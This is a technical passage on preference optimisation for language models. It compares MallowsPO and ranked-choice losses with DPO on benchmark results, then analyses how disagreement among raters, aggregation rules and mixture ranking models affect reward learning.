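The larger experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst became the training pair. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 questions against its own. Because such judges favour long answers, the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for differences in length. Chen and colleagues added the dispersion factor to DPO and to two of its variants. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and SimPO drops the reference policy, averages the log-probability over the length of the answer and demands a minimum margin. Standard deviations are in brackets:

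| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.55% (0.79) | 42.02% (1.53) |
| DPO with dispersion factor | 43.10% (0.77) | 43.02% (1.57) |
| IPO | 43.38% (0.84) | 43.52% (1.45) |
| IPO with dispersion factor | 44.73% (0.87) | 44.87% (1.46) |
| SimPO | 50.04% (0.77) | 42.11% (1.46) |
| SimPO with dispersion factor | 51.89% (0.81) | 43.76% (1.47) |

The length-controlled gain over DPO is 0.55 points, which is smaller than the spread of either figure. The gain over SimPO is 1.85 points, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. They probably are not, because both models answer the same questions, so the evidence may be somewhat stronger. Chen and colleagues also repeated the DPO comparison with ten random seeds, and the version with the factor had a higher mean and a higher best score.

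Chen and colleagues compared MallowsPO with DPO at six combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, and the dispersion factor helped in five. The settings mattered far more than the method, since DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 27.4% to 42.6% across them. The factor works like a separate $\beta$ for each prompt, so varying $\beta$ may help, and it may hardly matter which prompt gets which value. Shuffling the factors among the prompts and training again would test this. Chen and colleagues leave open why MallowsPO does better than DPO and how the dispersion index contributes.

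A partly independent test comes from Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, a study of which additions to DPO really help. Three of its authors also worked on MallowsPO. The study used the same base model, prompts and reward model, trained for three passes through the data, and added a second judge, Llama-3-70B. The table shows win rates before and after adding the dispersion factor to three methods:

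| Starting point | Length-controlled, GPT-4 judge | Raw, GPT-4 judge | Length-controlled, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88 → 41.14 | 42.29 → 41.44 | 57.78 → 60.06 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 44.27 → 45.92 | 42.37 → 42.36 | 61.37 → 61.88 |
| All the other components | 48.52 → 51.66 | 45.88 → 47.92 | 63.37 → 63.94 |

Length normalisation divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. The last row also includes a modified reference policy and an adjusted learning-rate schedule. On plain DPO, the factor made the GPT-4 results slightly worse, and the average change over both judges and both kinds of win rate was only +0.16 points. In the full method, it added 3.14 points with GPT-4 as the judge, well outside the spread of about 0.8, but only 0.57 with Llama. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best settings as they added components, so some of the larger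 gain may come from tuning. The factor seems to help in some combinations, but its effect on DPO alone is too small and inconsistent to establish.

### A loss that counts wrongly ordered answers

MallowsPO covers only pairs. Tang and Feng apply the same substitution to their model with the reverse major index, in which the probability of choosing an answer from a set $S$ is proportional to $\phi^u$, where $u$ is the number of answers in the set that the central ranking puts above it. The negative logarithm is $-u\log\phi$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. With the policy's implied rewards in place of the central ranking, $u$ is the number of answers that the policy wrongly puts ahead of the chosen one:

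$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\sum_{y\in S,\,y\neq y_w}\mathbb{1}\big[h_\theta(x,y)>h_\theta(x,y_w)\big]\Big].$$

Each mistake costs the same, however large the margin. This is more faithful to the idea of a ranking than MallowsPO is, but gradient methods cannot minimise the loss, because a tiny change to the policy usually leaves the order of the answers as it was. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere. Tang and Feng replace each count of 0 or 1 with the logistic function $\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y)-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. For a single pair, the loss becomes

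$$-\log\phi(x)\cdot\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

It can never exceed $-\log\phi(x)$, whereas DPO's loss grows without limit as the policy's order becomes more wrong. The difference shows in how hard each loss pushes the policy to correct a pair (here with $-\log\phi=1$, and leaving out the common factor $\beta$):

| Margin of preferred answer | DPO loss | DPO push | Ranked-choice loss | Ranked-choice push |
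|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. The ranked-choice loss gives the most weight to close pairs and very little to a preference label that strongly contradicts the policy. This helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the policy is wrong. Tang and Feng think robustness to noisy feedback may help explain their results.

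Smoothing makes the loss depend on the size of the margin again, not just on order. Tang and Feng count this as a benefit because it pushes the policy to separate good answers clearly from bad ones. The smoothed loss is also no longer the exact negative logarithm of a probability. At $\phi=0.5$ and equal implied rewards, the two possible verdicts on a pair would have probabilities of 0.471 each, which add up to 0.943 instead of 1.

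Here the dispersion is outside the logistic function, so it only weights the prompt, unlike in MallowsPO. A policy flexible enough to order every prompt's answers separately would have the same optimum whatever the weights. The weights therefore matter only when improving the answers to one prompt makes the answers to another worse. Tang and Feng estimate them with the entropy proxy, averaged over all the answers in the set, so the estimates have the same problems as the proxy.

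For a top-$k$ list $y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k$ from $m$ answers, the smoothed loss is

$$-\log\phi(x)\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(m-i)\,\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_{i+1})-h_\theta(x,y_i)\big)+\sum_{y\ \text{not listed}}\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y)-h_\theta(x,y_k)\big)\Big].$$

The comparisons have the same weights as when Tang and Feng fit a central ranking to such lists. For a top-2 list from five answers, the comparison between the two listed answers has four sevenths of the total weight. This comparison may also be the hardest to label correctly, since the two best answers are often close in quality.

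### Experiments with ranked choices

Tang and Feng generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with Skywork-Reward-V2, another reward model. For pairs they kept the best and the worst, and for ranked choices they cut the complete ranking off after the first $k$ places. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rates were:

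| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 of 5 | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Mallows, best of 5 | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 67.6% |
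| Mallows, top 2 of 5 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

For the trained models, the standard errors are 0.2 to 0.4 points for the length-controlled rate, about 1.7 for the raw rate and about 1 for the UltraFeedback prompts. The 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way.

The top-2 version beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw win rate, but by only 0.7 (41.95% against 41.24%) once the benchmark corrects for length. Much of the raw gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. SimPO's corrected win rate is higher than both, at 44.15%. Arena-Hard and the UltraFeedback test have no such correction. When Tang and Feng repeated Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the top-2 version lost its advantage, scoring 25.8% against 25.9% for DPO and 27.2% for SimPO. The Mallows version trained on pairs scored highest, at 27.4%, but its interval overlaps with theirs.

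Richer feedback explains only part of the gain in raw win rate over DPO. The pairwise version used the same best-and-worst pairs as DPO, and changing the loss alone raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points but lowered the length-controlled rate by 1.9. Replacing the pairs with top-2 lists then raised the raw rate by another 4.3 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.6.

The results on two other base models, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, are mixed:

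| Base model | Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | DPO | 58.0% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemma | SimPO | 54.1% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemma | Mallows, top 2 of 5 | 55.6% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral | DPO | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| Mistral | SimPO | 26.3% | 30.1% | 19.3% |
| Mistral | Mallows, top 2 of 5 | 29.6% | 37.6% | 16.9% |

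DPO has the best length-controlled result on Gemma, and SimPO has the best Arena-Hard result on Mistral, although Tang and Feng conclude that the top-2 method consistently outperforms its competitors. The strongest evidence for the top-2 method is AlpacaEval 2 on Mistral, where it leads with and without the correction for length.

They also varied the number of answers in the set and the length of the list, again with Llama:

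| Answers in the set | Places reported | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 40.3% | 50.5% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 39.6% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

A top-4 list of five answers is a complete ranking, yet it did no better than a top-2 list. The differences on Arena-Hard and in raw win rate are mostly within the margin of error. The differences in length-controlled win rate are larger than its standard errors, but those reflect uncertainty in the evaluation, not variation between training runs.

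Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places add noise because they are harder to order, and that asking for them would burden annotators. Only the first reason can apply to this experiment, which had no annotators. The form of the loss may also contribute, though this is untested. With a complete ranking, the loss compares only neighbouring answers, which have the closest scores, and never compares the best answer with the worst.

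Larger sets also take longer to process. Training took 1.5 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with sets of five, however many places each list included. Training with DPO on all the pairs implied by the top-2 lists took 11.5 hours. The top-2 method needed about 40% of the data to match the AlpacaEval 2 results of DPO trained on the full dataset.

### Labels without raters

In all the experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the training rankings came from sorting scores given by ArmoRM or Skywork, not from human judgments. A fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, so its ranking of five answers never varies. If it were the only rater, the best-fitting $\phi$ would approach zero on every prompt. The dispersion that the entropy proxy assigns to these prompts therefore does not reflect any disagreement in the data.

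The gains at this scale suggest that a bounded loss, larger sets of answers or a separate $\beta$ for each prompt can help a model imitate a reward model's preferences and score better with an automatic judge. The experiments do not test whether people's rankings follow a Mallows model, or whether allowing for people's disagreement improves training. The judge is also only a rough substitute for people. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments on AlpacaEval 2 agree with human ones 68.5% of the time.

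The Pythia experiments trained on human preferences but used the same entropy proxy, so they do not test a measured level of disagreement either. Sana and colleagues also trained on human preferences, but they used DPO for training and a Mallows model only to rank the finished models. A direct test would need several people's rankings of the same answers. A developer could estimate $\phi(x)$ from how much those people disagree, train one model with these estimates and another with the entropy proxy, and ask people who did not contribute to the training data to judge the results.

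## What goes wrong when raters do not share a central ranking

Even a developer who estimated $\phi(x)$ from people's rankings, rather than from a model's entropy, would need to know why those people disagreed. Raters may judge carelessly, the answers may be almost equally good, or groups of raters may want different things. A Mallows model has one parameter for all three kinds of disagreement, so each of them raises $\phi$.

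The remedies differ. Carelessness averages out with more raters, and a near-tie does little harm because either answer will do. If groups want different things, averaging their rankings sides with the larger group or produces a compromise that may suit neither. Asking people again helps to tell the cases apart:

| Source of disagreement | Same rater judges the same pair again | Same rater judges other answers |
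|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdict often changes | Errors in no particular direction |
| Nearly equal answers | Verdict often changes | Clear verdicts where answers differ more |
| Different wants | Verdict seldom changes | The same taste reappears |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had people judge 75 pairs of answers in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This small sample gives a rough baseline. If a rater has an 80% chance of choosing the answer they lean towards, two verdicts match 68% of the time. Two raters with identical leanings would match just as often, so people can disagree on about a third of pairs without any difference in taste.

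### Two groups with opposite orders

Suppose half the raters centre on A≻B≻C≻D and half on the reverse, D≻C≻B≻A, each with $\phi=0.5$. Half of all raters then prefer A to B, made up of two thirds of the first group and one third of the second. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the mean distance from any candidate centre is 3, half of the six pairs. The best-fitting $\phi$ is therefore 1, which makes all 24 rankings equally likely, and the choice of centre makes no difference. A developer would conclude from this fit that raters have no preference, although each group has a clear preference.

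With a 60/40 split, the best centre is the majority's order. The mean distance from it is $0.6\times1.64+0.4\times4.36=2.73$, which gives $\phi\approx0.88$. The fitted model describes one population that barely agrees on A≻B≻C≻D:

| Distance from A≻B≻C≻D | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 24.6% |
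| 4 | 14.0% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 2.8% |

The minority's central order, D≻C≻B≻A, is the second most common ranking in this population, but the fitted model gives it the lowest probability of the 24 possible rankings.

Pairwise shares would not reveal the mistake. In the population, 53.3% of raters prefer A to B, 55.2% prefer A to C and 56.8% prefer A to D. The fitted model predicts 53.1%, 55.2% and 57.3%. Most preference datasets contain only anonymous pairs, and anyone working from such data would find that the single-centre model fits it almost perfectly.

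The error carries over into training. The factor in the Spearman version of MallowsPO is 0.26 at $\phi=0.88$, compared with 1.39 at $\phi=0.5$, the dispersion within each group. Training would at first give the prompt less than a fifth of the weight implied by either group's dispersion, and what little the model learned from the prompt would favour the majority.

### A cycle that no rater holds

The majority cycle described earlier for three raters can also arise among groups of raters. If three equal groups are centred on A≻B≻C≻D, B≻C≻A≻D and C≻A≻B≻D, again with $\phi=0.5$, then 52.4% of raters prefer A to B, 52.4% prefer B to C, and 52.4% prefer C to A. All three central rankings place D last, and 75.6% of raters prefer A to D, with the same share preferring B to D and C to D.

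The three groups' centres tie as the best central ranking, with $\phi\approx0.69$. In a real sample, chance would decide which of them wins. If A≻B≻C≻D wins, the fitted model predicts that 65% of raters prefer A to C, when a small majority prefers C. It also predicts that only 59% prefer C to D. Both predictions are wrong because the model uses a single dispersion for the nearly even split at the top and the fairly broad agreement about D. More raters would make the estimate of $\phi$ more precise but would not produce a shared order, because none exists.

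### What Bradley–Terry does with the same raters

Score-based models also reduce raters with different rankings to a single order. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward orders the answers by Borda count, the points total used earlier as a shortcut to the central ranking.

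The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Write $P(y\succ y')$ for the share of all raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y').$$

The left side is the total win probability that the model assigns to $y$, and it is larger for answers with higher rewards. The right side is the answer's Borda count divided by the number of raters, so the two orders must agree. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a solution, which leaves the order unchanged.)

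The earlier example in which Borda count contradicted the majority extends to four answers. Suppose 60% of raters report A≻B≻C≻D and 40% report B≻C≻D≻A, with no scatter:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most raters prefer A to every other answer, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted Bradley–Terry model implies that about 69% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. Fitting a single Mallows model gives A≻B≻C≻D with $\phi\approx0.37$. This ranking puts the majority's favorite first but doesn't show that 40% of raters put A last. B is arguably the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. A developer who fits either model is choosing a voting rule, probably without noticing.

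*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and shows that the outcome depends on which answers the developer samples. In the table above, if A and B appear equally often, A overtakes B once C and D together make up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

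In another of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is highest for long and short summaries, but DPO favours medium. By their numbers, however, a medium summary beats either of the others only 50.3% of the time.

Borda count and the Kemeny ranking both ignore how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training suppresses it. This makes the assistant slightly more convenient for the majority but may keep a minority from learning how to pay for college. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average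 benefit using comparisons alone. Even when people disagree, Bradley–Terry does recover that ranking if the disagreement consists of independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

### Evidence that raters of AI answers differ

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much of the disagreement between raters is systematic. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers.

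Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if its raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, of which a pair could have several. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
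| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most disagreement has been attributed to individual taste rather than mistakes by raters, but the rate of disagreement alone can't support this. If four raters share a leaning and each independently follows it 80% of the time, at least one dissents on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% observed. Labels recording that two answers differed in length are suggestive, but they don't show that length divided the raters, since pairs on which raters agreed may differ in length just as often. Better evidence comes from the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, which near-ties can hardly explain.

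Reward models tend to miss disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every rater's judgment instead of the majority's.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the raters for the sortition study, records people's backgrounds alongside their ratings. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including two samples of 300 meant to represent the UK and the US. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave. Each then held up to six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect",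 which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

Different groups of participants ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, Llama-7B seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two groups seldom judged the same answers.

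Another PRISM result is weaker evidence against a shared central ranking than it seems. In the US sample, the most popular AI model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. But a single Mallows model for four answers with $\phi\approx0.61$, in which all raters share a central ranking, gives the top answer in that ranking the same share of first choices.

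In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to test whether individual tastes last. When shown their earlier description of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and another was also trained on that participant's own ratings.

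The individually tailored model's odds of ranking first were 1.7 times those of an untrained baseline, and the pooled model's were 1.6 times. The rankings did not reliably separate the two models, and the tailored model scored only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. This suggests that either these people mostly wanted the same things or the method captured individual tastes poorly. Noise also limits what any method could achieve. Kirk and colleagues converted a participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same session. Kendall's τ was 0.57, so the two rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs.

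The answers raters are shown also limit how much disagreement can appear. If none of the answers to a grieving user mentions faith, for example, religious and secular raters cannot express a disagreement about it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among a default model answer and three answers written to reflect different values, such as a traditional, a secular and a balanced view. Preferences varied widely within every country, yet when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of participants.

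Instructions can also hide differences between raters. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) argue in *PAL* that the rigid rubrics used to create current datasets remove these differences. OpenAI's instructions on which qualities to prioritize are an example of such rubrics.

In the five-country survey, participants' average scores formed a single hump around the balanced answers, which suggests a continuum of tastes rather than separate camps. A few central rankings could only approximate such a continuum. But each score averages a small number of choices, so noise may have widened the hump or blurred two humps into one. The same project released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, making it one of the better places to look for groups of raters.

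### Looking for more than one centre

The earlier check of fit, which compares observed and predicted distances from the centre, can also reveal a second group. Two opposed groups should produce two peaks, one near zero and one near the maximum, but only if each group is tightly clustered. With a 60/40 split and $\phi=0.3$ in each group, the share of rankings falls from 23% at distance 0 to 6% at distance 3, then rises to 16% at distance 6. At $\phi=0.5$, the table above shows no second peak. Instead, there are more rankings at both ends than the model predicts, including three times as many complete reversals.

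A second test checks whether raters' deviations from the central ranking are correlated. In a single Mallows model, whether a rater reverses A and B is independent of whether they reverse C and D. In the 60/40 population, 52% of raters who put B above A also put D above C, compared with 42% of the others. Detecting a difference of that size on one prompt takes several hundred raters.

Following each rater across prompts is a far more powerful test. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the longer of two answers two thirds of the time and the other 40% choose the shorter one two thirds of the time. Over 20 prompts, the number of longer answers that a rater chooses has a standard deviation of 3.9. If everyone shared the population's average preference, the standard deviation would be 2.2. The test also distinguishes raters who prefer shorter answers from careless ones, because raters who guess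 would choose about ten longer answers and those who prefer shorter ones would choose about seven. The test only works if the dataset records who gave each verdict.

The third test, held-out likelihood, fits models with one and two centres to some of the rankings and checks which model gives the rest a higher probability. For the evenly split population, the true two-group model has an average log-likelihood of −3.07 per ranking, compared with −3.18 for the single-centre fit, which does no better than guessing. Even if both models' parameters were known, it would take nearly 30 rankings of the same answers before the data were 20 times as probable under the two-group model. Three raters per prompt are therefore too few to distinguish the models unless the same groups reappear across prompts. A better score for two centres may also mean only that a single dispersion was too rigid, so the comparison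 should include the generalised Mallows and Plackett–Luce models.

Majority cycles are a less reliable sign. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two panels of five professional designers rank images from four AI models on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. The average τ between two designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image showed the requested text correctly. If there is a single centre, these values correspond to $\phi$ of about 0.64 and 0.5, so the running example is realistic for judgments like these. The designers' majority verdicts contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these cycle rates rule out factions.

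The conclusion is too strong, because only some kinds of faction produce cycles. If three designers always ranked the images one way and two always ranked them the opposite way, the majority ranking would match that of the three and contain no cycle. That split would make the average τ negative, so the positive average is better evidence against it, but it does not exclude a smaller minority. One designer on the first panel belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all of the first panel's five criteria. That person may have been careless or had different taste. A designer who guessed would have an average τ near zero with the others, and one with opposite taste would have a negative one.

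For datasets with one verdict per pair and no rater identities, Siththaranjan and colleagues offer an indirect check on whether raters share a ranking. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and a statistic called $r^2$ measures how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between the answers' averages. They tried it on Anthropic's dialogues, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The model had no access to the raters' instructions, so the drop came from the conflict between the two sets of verdicts. But erratic raters would also lower $r^2$, so a low value is a reason to collect repeated judgments from identifiable raters before fitting separate groups.

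## Mixtures of ranking models

A mixture model gives each group of raters its own central ranking, so opposed groups no longer cancel out. Suppose that raters fall into $k$ groups, and that group $c$ has a share $w_c$ of the raters, a central ranking $\mu_0^{(c)}$ and a dispersion $\phi_c$. A rater picked at random then reports the ranking $\mu$ with probability

$$P(\mu)=\sum_{c=1}^{k} w_c\,\frac{\phi_c^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0^{(c)})}}{Z(\phi_c)}.$$

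Murphy and Martin (2003) extended distance-based models to populations made up of several groups, each with its own model, in *Mixtures of distance-based models for ranking data*. Datasets don't record which group each rater belongs to, so a developer has to infer the groups and their models together. If the groups were known, the developer could simply fit an ordinary Mallows model to each one.

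### Expectation–maximisation with two groups

The usual tool is expectation–maximisation, which Lu and Boutilier use to fill in missing preferences. Here the missing information is each rater's group. The method starts from a guess at the shares, centres and dispersions and then alternates between two steps:

1. For every ranking $\mu_i$ and every group $c$, compute the probability $\gamma_{ic}$ that the ranking came from that group.
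2. Refit each group, counting $\mu_i$ as a fraction $\gamma_{ic}$ of a ranking.

The group probabilities follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{ic}=\frac{w_c\,\phi_c^{\,d(\mu_i,\mu_0^{(c)})}/Z(\phi_c)}{\sum_{c'}w_{c'}\,\phi_{c'}^{\,d(\mu_i,\mu_0^{(c')})}/Z(\phi_{c'})}.$$

The second step sets each group's share to the average of its $\gamma_{ic}$. It sets the group's centre to a weighted Kemeny ranking, the ranking $\mu$ that minimises $\sum_i\gamma_{ic}\,d(\mu_i,\mu)$. It then chooses the dispersion that makes the model's mean distance equal to the weighted mean distance in the data. If the program finds the weighted Kemeny ranking exactly, no round can lower the likelihood.

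The two equal groups from the last section are centred on A≻B≻C≻D (the A-first group) and D≻C≻B≻A (the D-first group), each with $\phi=0.5$. The ranking B≻A≻C≻D is one swap from the A-first centre and five from the D-first centre, so it came from the A-first group with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.5^5)$, or 0.94. A single vote for A over B is much weaker evidence. Two thirds of the A-first group and one third of the D-first group would cast it, so the probability that it came from the A-first group is only 0.67.

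Now suppose that a developer has a very large sample of complete rankings from these raters and starts from the right centres and shares, but guesses $\phi=0.8$ for both groups. The first step gives the probabilities in the third column:

| Distance from A≻B≻C≻D | Share of raters | Probability of A-first group at $\phi=0.8$ | At the true $\phi=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
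| 2 | 15.9% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 15.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 16.2% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 10.3% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

With these weights, the rankings in the A-first group have a mean distance of 2.30 from A≻B≻C≻D. A Mallows model has that mean distance at $\phi=0.72$, which becomes the new estimate. The centres do not change. The next two rounds give 0.63 and 0.57, and the estimate keeps falling towards 0.5.

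A developer who assigned each ranking wholly to the group with the nearer centre, rather than splitting it between the groups, would find a mean distance of 1.42 and estimate $\phi$ at 0.43. Both figures would be too low, because the rankings furthest from their own group's centre would count towards the other group. Even with the true parameters, this method would put 16% of raters in the wrong group.

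### Pooling one rater's verdicts

A rater who judges many prompts gives the model much more to go on. If the rater's group is the same on every prompt, the probabilities of all their reports multiply:

$$\gamma_{rc}\ \propto\ w_c\prod_{j}P_c(R_j),$$

where $R_j$ is what rater $r$ reported on prompt $j$ and $P_c$ is its probability in group $c$. Recall the raters of whom 60% choose the longer of two answers two thirds of the time, while 40% choose the shorter one two thirds of the time. One vote for a longer answer puts a rater in the larger group with probability 0.75. If the rater chooses the longer answer on 13 of 20 prompts, the probability is 0.99. Assigning raters to their more probable group goes wrong for a third of them after one prompt and for about 6% after 20.

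Pooling rankings across prompts requires rater identities and assumes that each rater's tastes carry over from one prompt to another. That assumption fails for a rater who likes short answers to factual questions but long stories.

For AI answers, each group needs a separate central ranking for every prompt, and three raters per prompt are too few to estimate even one. A developer therefore needs a model that predicts each group's central ranking from the text of the answers.

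### Poor starting points and the number of groups

Expectation–maximisation can converge to a poor solution. If both groups start with the same centre and dispersion, the algorithm assigns every ranking to each group with probability equal to that group's share. Refitting then gives the groups identical parameters again, so further rounds never separate them. Other starting points can still lead to a local optimum, so the developer should try many and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

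Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models*, measured how often the method fails. They simulated five million rankings of ten items from two groups with random shares and dispersions, and counted how often expectation–maximisation with random starting centres found both true centres exactly. The last column shows their own algorithm, which appears below:

| Distance between the two centres (maximum 45) | Expectation–maximisation | Algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues |
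|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 10% | 70% |
| 16 | 30% | 60% |
| 24 | 30% | 100% |
| 35 | 60% | 100% |
| 45 | 60% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and a user who tried many starting points would probably do better. But with five million rankings, lack of data can hardly explain why the method failed to find completely opposed centres in 40% of runs.

The developer also has to choose $k$. Comparing likelihoods isn't enough, because adding a group never lowers the maximum likelihood. With four answers, a model with 24 groups could reproduce any dataset perfectly by giving each possible ranking its own group. The package documented as *Finite Mixtures of Mallows Models with Spearman Distance for Full and Partial Rankings* offers two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalize models for having more parameters. BIC is $-2\log L+p\log N$ for $p$ parameters and $N$ rankings,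 and lower values are better.

It is unclear how many parameters a central ranking should count as. In the example with two opposed groups, the mixture has one share and two dispersions, while the single-centre model has one dispersion. If centres count as zero parameters, the mixture has the better BIC on average once there are about 32 raters. If the extra centre counts as three parameters, this takes about 108 raters. Comparing likelihood on held-out rankings avoids this question but leaves less data for fitting.

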